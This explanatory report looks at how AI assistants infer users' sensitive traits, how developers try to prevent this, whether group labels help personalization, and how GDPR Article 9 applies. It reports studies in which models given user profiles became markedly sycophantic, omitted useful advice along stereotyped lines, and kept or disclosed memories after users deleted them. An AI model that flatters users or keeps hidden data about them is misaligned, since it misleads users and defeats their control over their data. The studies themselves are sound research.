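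These results make the effect look larger than it is. Kearney and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer. For medicine and law, they also chose the questions where the models were least certain. Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of the experiment with other models and recorded the actual answers. Where groups differed significantly, the two furthest apart received different answers to about one question in 50 on average, and their recommended salaries differed by $342. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

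The topic of the earlier conversation explained far more of this variation than the user's group did. For example, users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often than users elsewhere, and the models were more likely to recommend seeing a doctor after a conversation about pets. People in those regions therefore got slightly different medical advice. This could happen without the models inferring where users lived, so a rule against inferring traits would not prevent it.

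Inference also complicates testing. A developer might add "User is Muslim" to the assistant's memory and check whether the answers change. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, a study from January 2026, compared explicit labels with first names, dialect and past conversations, and found that they lead to different conclusions about bias. An assistant that passes the test with the label might still treat Muslim users differently because of what they talk about.

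### Instructions and refusals

The easiest countermeasure is to tell the model not to use information about sensitive traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed Llama and Qwen to consider possible bias from stated or inferred user characteristics and to give every group fair advice.

| Questions about | Significant group differences, before and after | Average gap between the most distinct groups, before and after |
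|---|---|---|
| Politics | 16 → 9 | 0.72 → 0.60 percentage points |
| Public benefits | 15 → 14 | 2.16 → 2.42 percentage points |
| Salaries | 18 → 18 | $334 → $336 |

The instruction helped only with politics. It may have failed elsewhere because the models were responding to the topic rather than to a guess about the user. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such instructions. In *Tailored to you*, a 2026 study of personalization over time, researchers told the model to use the facts supplied about each participant without speculating further. They concluded that their results did not cover inferred personalization, but they did not establish that the model had stopped making inferences.

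Developers can also try to make models refuse when someone asks them to profile a person. In the 2023 Reddit study, models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, depending on the company. Kimi K2.6 still answered 93% of the requests in 2026, and the conversations it refused to assess were mostly on controversial subjects. *Stop Tracking Me!*, a paper from February 2026, combines rewriting the text with making models refuse, and reports that correct guesses by open models fell from about 50% to below 5%. A refusal keeps the guess out of the answer, but the clues remain in whatever text is left, and someone else can give that text to a model that doesn't refuse.

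### Rewriting the text

Anonymization removes clues from text before the model reads it. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the tool was meant to remove every mention of a place. The tool worked best where writers had stated a fact openly, cutting accuracy from 85% to 44%. For the facts human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the tool left slang and context in place.

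Newer anonymizers use language models to rewrite whole passages. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to rewrite a text, try to infer the writer's traits from the new version, and judge whether the meaning has survived. This handles indirect clues better than deleting words does, but it needs a capable model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that similar methods are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, where the rewritten text is no longer much use. Phones can run only these smaller models, so a user who wants to hide her religion from the company may have to send her original message to another company's server first.

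The tool that Dash and colleagues built to reword revealing messages blocked nearly all sensitive attributions, but they measured usefulness by how close the new query was in meaning to the old one, and did not test whether the assistant's answer was as good. The fasting user's question, for example, could be reworded as "When should I take a tablet with my two meals?" This is close in meaning to her original question, but without the meal times the assistant can't tell her how far apart the doses will be.

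### Removing a concept from activations

Concept erasure leaves the text alone and changes the activations instead. In the simplest version, researchers find a direction, v, along which the activations vary with the trait, and subtract that part:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

where v has length 1. If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A linear probe can no longer use the first number. But the trait may not lie along a single direction. If people who fast tend to have two activations with the same sign, and other people tend to have two with opposite signs, neither number is informative alone, but together they are.

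Newer methods try to remove such combinations too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested one on short biographies by erasing gender while trying to preserve profession. Three new kinds of probe, trained from scratch on the altered activations, identified gender 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They still identified profession 73% to 75% of the time.

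That is close to complete removal, but the task was much easier than erasing a trait from an assistant. The researchers knew which trait to erase and had only one task to preserve. A chatbot has to keep working on every subject, and more thorough erasure removes more information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the trait became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the activations, but each discarded dimension may hold something else the model needs. If a developer erased religion completely, the assistant might also be unable to explain Ramadan to a user.

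### Filtering what memory keeps

A developer can let the model read everything and control only what the system saves. OpenAI says it does this for sensitive details, but Dash and colleagues found that some were saved anyway. Selective saving still seems to reduce how much is exposed. The researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and found that if every message triggered a new entry, the entries would reveal even more sensitive information.

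Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two users with unusual personal details, so any detail an assistant later repeated must have come from that account's memory rather than general knowledge. All five assistants stored a wide range of personal details, including health information. On average, the memory visible to users held about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

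Deletion substantially reduced the leakage, but after the researchers had deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed some details, including some about health and self-harm. Pasted text containing words such as "remember" increased what Copilot stored by 25% and what Claude stored by 15%, even though the user only wanted help with a task. These percentages are rough because the study used two invented users. But because visible and stored memory differ, a regulator can't check a filter just by reading the list of memories shown to users.

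A filter that works perfectly also removes the information needed for personalization, so the fasting user has to mention her fast in every new conversation unless she consents to having it stored.

### Does an unlabelled representation reveal a trait?

A user vector is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this test to any value a system computes about someone. It is less clear whether a vector or a set of activations with no readable label also "reveals" that person's religion under Article 9.

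A company's best argument starts from the fact that a model's activations can't contain more information about a user's religion than her text does, because the model calculates them from that text. To read her religion from the activations, someone has to build a probe using data from other people whose religion is known. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes a model's associations between language and identity as "statistical rather than symbolic". If the possibility of such an analysis were enough to bring data under Article 9, the article would cover almost any message. The Court of Justice avoided a similar result in the doping case.

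The same information can be far easier to extract in one form than in another. Staab and colleagues estimated that models could profile people 240 times faster than human readers and at a hundredth of the cost. Staufer concludes that a model's associations are personal data if they concern an identifiable person and someone could retrieve them by means reasonably likely to be used. The company that owns the model can train a probe or ask the model what it has inferred about the user. *PETLP* (2025) notes that European data protection authorities accepted in 2018 that profiling can turn ordinary data into special-category data. The Court's later judgments on inference support that position.

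The reply is stronger for stored vectors than for activations. Activations discarded after each answer add little to the risk that the message itself already creates, so there is little reason to treat them separately. A saved vector stays linked to the account and can accumulate evidence from hundreds of conversations. If a probe can use it to raise the estimated probability of an illness from 5% to 96%, the company can hardly deny that the vector reveals something about health. If the probe raises it only to 30%, the company has a better case for denying this, as long as nobody runs the probe and records the result.

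None of the countermeasures comes close to preventing a general assistant from inferring sensitive traits while keeping it useful, so a ban on every possible deduction would nearly ban assistants with long memories. A narrower rule would forbid companies to record a deduced trait or deliberately act on it. Companies can comply with that rule without an Article 9 exception, and regulators can test whether they do. Because the Court rejected intent as a test, the rule is hard to present as one about purpose, but courts could reach much the same result by requiring a demonstrated link between the stored data and the trait before finding that the data "reveal" it. Even then, an assistant that had recorded nothing about a user's religion might give her different medical or salary advice because she often talks about fasting, and only comparing the answers that different groups receive would show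 the difference.

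## Does knowing a person's group improve alignment?

If an assistant can hardly avoid picking up clues about a user's religion or politics, it matters how useful those clues are. A developer that already knows which answers a user prefers may gain little from also knowing her group. Article 9 would then restrict personalized alignment less than it first appears to, unless the record of her preferences is also special-category data.

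### How much labels explained before 2025

Early studies found that a person's background is usually a weak guide to what they think of a text. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) used linear regression and found that, for many language tasks, background explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements. Explaining 10% of the variation reduces a predictor's typical error by only about 5%, because the error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variation (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). Where background explained little, adding it to a model's prompt barely changed the model's accuracy.

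Group labels could still help even when better evidence about a person is available. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2023) describes earlier work in which models predicted individuals' opinions best when given both their demographics and their relevant past opinions.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this question in chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people talked about. About 11% of the relationships they tested were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did.

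But knowing what people ask about isn't enough to know which answer they want. In one cluster of nearly identical prompts, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that individuals disagreed about answers even when the prompt was the same.

### Labels compared with past ratings and written values

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared labels directly with other descriptions of a person. They trained a model to predict people's ratings from their demographics, from examples of their past ratings, or from a value profile, a short text about their values that another model had written after reading those examples. They measured each description's worth as

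information = loss without the description − loss with it

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual rating. The test used people whose ratings were not in the training data.

Past ratings were the most informative input on the four largest datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgements. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information. Demographics generally added little, and the gain was not statistically significant. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation was so informative that demographics beat the value profiles. Combining profiles and demographics usually worked best, so demographic labels can add information that a short profile leaves out. Using party affiliation is difficult for developers in Europe, however, because political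 opinion is one of the traits that Article 9 protects.

*ExpertIVS* (2026) later found a similar result. It had models imitate respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries, using written descriptions of each person's values. Removing demographics lowered average accuracy from 90.78% to 90.54%. However, those descriptions were detailed, and a developer has nothing like them for a new user.

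A model can respond to a demographic label without using it well. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested predictions of people's movements rather than their preferences. Demographic details changed the model's predictions but produced no detectable gain in accuracy, even when the model had no record of where the person had been. Labels might be expected to help most with new users, who have no such record, but accuracy without it was only slightly above chance, so the result is weak evidence about them.

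### What people chose in a blind test

Most studies of personalization use simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead invited 530 of the PRISM participants back two years after they gave their ratings. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first answer.

| Model | Share of first choices |
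|---|---|
| Trained with a user vector learned from the person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's pooled ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic model | 22.0% |
| Generic model with details about the person in its prompt | 17.7% |

Putting personal details in the prompt did worse than using none. Prompts with only demographics, such as age, gender and employment, earned an average rating of 52 out of 100. Prompts that also summarized the person's stated preferences and earlier conversations averaged 59. The model with learned user vectors averaged 65.

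Prompted models did worse partly because they wrote shorter answers, and each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. The models were also small by current standards, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better on leading ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against crude demographic prompts than against memory in a product like ChatGPT.

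Training on the individual's own ratings beat pooled training by only 1.46 points out of 100. That could mean personalization matters little once developers gather feedback from a varied population, or that a few people gain a lot while most gain little. If 4% of users gained 20 points and everyone else gained 0.7, the average gain would also be about 1.5. The average across all 100,000 users is therefore weak evidence of how much personalization would help the 4,000 who fast.

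Participants also rated how acceptable the methods were. Those that learn from what people deliberately tell the system, such as ratings and stated preferences, scored 74.2 out of 100, while those that rely on demographics, chat history, psychological characteristics or similar signals scored 52.5. The more acceptable methods were also more similar to the ones that worked.

### Tailoring to values and sensitivities

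In November 2026, Poole and Jahanbakhsh reported the clearest comparison between demographic labels and a questionnaire about values. Their profiles score 19 values, such as tradition, security and achievement, relative to the person's own average. For each question, a language model judges how relevant each value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplies:

priority = importance to the user × relevance to the question

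Suppose a user scores 1.2 on tradition, 0.8 on personal security and −0.9 on stimulation, and asks whether to miss a family gathering to travel. Multiplying these scores by relevance scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 gives priorities of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.9. The system then prompts the model to stress tradition and security and give less weight to stimulation.

The researchers had a language model invent 1,501 dilemmas and tested each approach on dilemmas they had kept out of training. In the table, a match of 1 means an answer ranked the relevant values exactly as the user did, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

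| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The values relevant to the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The relevant values plus LoRA adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics added almost nothing, even though they included politics. The test favours the questionnaire, because it measures whether an answer expresses the values on that questionnaire, not whether the user finds it helpful. A language model did the scoring. When 51 people read a sample of answers, they rated the expression of the targeted values at 4.62 on a six-point scale in personalized answers and 4.44 in answers without personalization, a modest difference. Users who cared most about power and achievement got the poorest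 match, perhaps because the model's training favours caution and concern for others.

Researchers can also infer a narrower preference from ratings. In July 2026, Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, estimated how sensitive each PRISM participant was to six kinds of toxic language. For insults, the estimate is

sensitivity = Σ(dislike × insult score) / Σ(dislike)

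where dislike is 1 minus the person's rating out of 100, and a classifier supplies the insult score. If someone gives 20 to an answer with an insult score of 0.6 and 90 to one with a score of 0.1, the sensitivity is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.54. Nobody needs to know the person's ethnicity or religion.

The team compared seven ways to adjust a small Llama model to these estimates. All of them brought its answers 28% to 47% closer to the toxicity levels of the answers people had preferred. The method with the 47% gain mostly made the language milder for everyone, while some methods with smaller overall gains did more to reduce the specific kinds of language each user disliked. A developer that reported only the 47% could mistake a general increase in politeness for personalization.

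The gains also differed by race and age, and one method made answers worse for mixed-race participants. Some of the groups were small, so Diaconescu and colleagues advise caution. Still, demographic data can show that a method fails a group even when they don't predict well what any one member wants.

### The case against tailoring by trait

Critics of trait-based tailoring argue that weak predictions are not the only problem. A model given someone's age, health or religion may respond with what it associates with people of that kind. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, from August 2026, measured this in 13 models. The researchers wrote profiles with ten attributes, including gender, economic status, and physical and mental health, and asked for advice on behalf of 50 imaginary people. For each person, they counted how many of the options useful to that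 person appeared in the model's advice.

GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without a profile, but only 34.2% with one. The chance that a model left out a useful option varied with the person's gender, age and physical health, often in line with social stereotypes. The person cannot easily notice this, because they don't see the answer somebody else would have received.

Profiles also made models more flattering. On a scale where 100 means no sign of flattery, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9 when it received a profile. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the responses reversed too. That result concerns stated preferences more than demographic traits, so a developer can't solve the problem just by replacing demographic labels with preferences. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, training on people's ratings raised flattery by half a point on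 a ten-point scale, and participants rewarded the flattery.

Some of these faults are easy to reduce. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to first consider whether it needed the personal information, its score for avoiding irrelevant personal references rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Because the study used invented conversation histories and unusually complete profiles, it is better read as a stress test than as an estimate of what ordinary users experience. Language models did most of the scoring, although human reviewers agreed with them about 85% to 90% of the time.

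*Tailored to you*, a September 2026 study from Google DeepMind, found fewer harms in a trial with real people. On five consecutive days, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot had their answers to a long personal survey, another group's had information from earlier sessions, and a third group's had neither. Participants felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, but personalization had no detectable effect on this. It also did not lead them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

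After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less willing to follow the advice, by roughly 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have caused the difference. By the fifth day, the gap had narrowed considerably. The rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, although they did not report sharing more. A five-day study of relationship advice can't rule out effects that take months to appear, or effects on people seeking advice about faith or illness.

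The evidence on persuasion is mixed. In a 2024 study summarised in *Tailored to you*, Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or existing attitudes had only a small effect compared with choices such as model size. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the value profile an assistant uses to give fitting advice could equally help someone else manipulate the user. Better training won't remove that risk, because it depends on who can use the profile.

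Finally, tailoring can give people different versions of the facts. One example in the toxicity study was the question of whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unadjusted model's answer focused on conquest and war. For a participant sensitive to attacks on identity, the adjusted model's answer focused on compassion and tolerance, and the measured error fell by 94.5%. If the first answer was unfair to Muslims, as it may well have been, everyone should get a better one. If only sensitive readers get it, the others still see the unfair version, and the two groups have less common ground for discussing the question.

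### What uniform answers cost

In June 2026, Gârbacea responded to such worries by arguing that uniform answers also shape people, by drawing them towards the majority's norms. Someone whose preferences on formality, detail and style are all in the minority gets answers that fit poorly on all three. Gârbacea also cites evidence that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that were neutral on contested questions, so a single shared model can also narrow opinion.

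The PRISM data support part of this reply. No model won a majority of participants. Even the best model for the American sample would have been a person's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others. In a simulation where 100 randomly chosen white Americans selected one model for everyone, the population as a whole did slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse.

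This does not make group labels a good basis for personalization. Gârbacea argues for learning individual preferences, partly because people in the same group differ. The small gap between pooled and individual training in *PRISM-X* also suggests that collecting feedback from a more varied population recovers much of what a uniform model loses, without requiring a profile of anyone using the model.

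Most supporters of personalization accept limits on it. *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), an influential proposal by Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen, Paul Röttger and Scott Hale, is mainly about who decides those limits. It has three tiers, in which governments and international bodies would set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies would add their own rules for their products, and users would tailor the model within what remains.

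Gârbacea's version of bounded personalization lets style, tone and level of detail follow the user freely. It requires safeguards for sensitive subjects and questions of value, including openness about the tailoring and a way to correct it. Factual accuracy and safety information must stay the same for everyone. Under these limits, the fasting user could ask for advice framed in the terms of her faith, but the assistant would still have to tell her that fasting on insulin can be dangerous.

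### When a trait changes the correct answer

Accurate advice can differ from person to person. Some decongestants raise blood pressure, so an assistant should know whether a user has high blood pressure before recommending one. Pregnancy also changes which painkillers are safe. Advice that ignores these traits can be wrong even if the user likes it.

A useful test is whether a competent adviser would change the answer after learning the person's trait, even if the person would prefer the original answer. A pharmacist would change their advice after learning that a customer has kidney disease. A good teacher wouldn't change their explanation of how a tax works after learning how a student votes, though they might choose different examples. Whether the student should support the tax is a matter of opinion, and predicting that opinion from the student's party encourages flattery.

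Religion can change the correct answer to some questions but not others. A user's fast limits when she can take a tablet with food, so it changes the correct schedule. Her religion does not change the evidence on whether the tablet works. If she asks what happens after death, she may want an answer from within her faith, but she can choose that kind of answer by asking for it.

Even where a trait matters, a specific fact is usually more useful than a group label. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's users are Muslim and 700 of them are fasting on a given day. If the assistant scheduled tablets around the fast for everyone labelled "Muslim", it would give 300 people the wrong times, including some who are not fasting because they are ill. It would also miss Bahá'ís who fast. Scheduling from the fact "no food or drink from dawn to sunset this month" would suit everyone to whom it applies, whatever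 their religion.

The law hinders personalization most when the answer depends on facts about health or religious practice, because the developer needs the protected information itself. But users can also see most easily in these cases why the assistant needs it. The assistant can ask, as a pharmacist would, whether a user is pregnant or has high blood pressure, and request explicit consent before storing the answer. Asking most helps people who don't realise that a condition is relevant.

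### Value profiles and Article 9

Ratings and value profiles predict matters of taste and opinion better than demographic labels do, but a developer that deleted the labels would be wrong to consider the legal problem solved, because value profiles can still reveal political views. In their comparison, Sorensen and colleagues grouped respondents to the political survey by value profile, without using demographics. One group consisted almost entirely of people who called themselves conservative, and another consisted mostly of liberals. Some profiles stated political views explicitly, such as one that began "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade".

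A profile like that reveals a political opinion even if the company doesn't store a party name beside it. Austrian courts similarly found that a pattern of scores across several parties revealed political opinion. Deeply held values may also count as philosophical beliefs, which Article 9 lists separately. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe value profiles as sensitive personal data and say that using them responsibly requires informed, revocable consent.

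Not every profile reveals so much. In *ExpertIVS*, a model inferred people's demographic answers from accounts of their values, with accuracy ranging from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom. Those figures average over several characteristics, so one of them could still be easy to infer. In a dataset on toxic language, Sorensen and colleagues found groups that differed mainly in their tolerance for offensive language and had almost the same demographic makeup. A developer that limits a profile to preferences of that kind, and tests whether anyone can predict religion or politics from it, has a much stronger argument that Article 9 does not apply.
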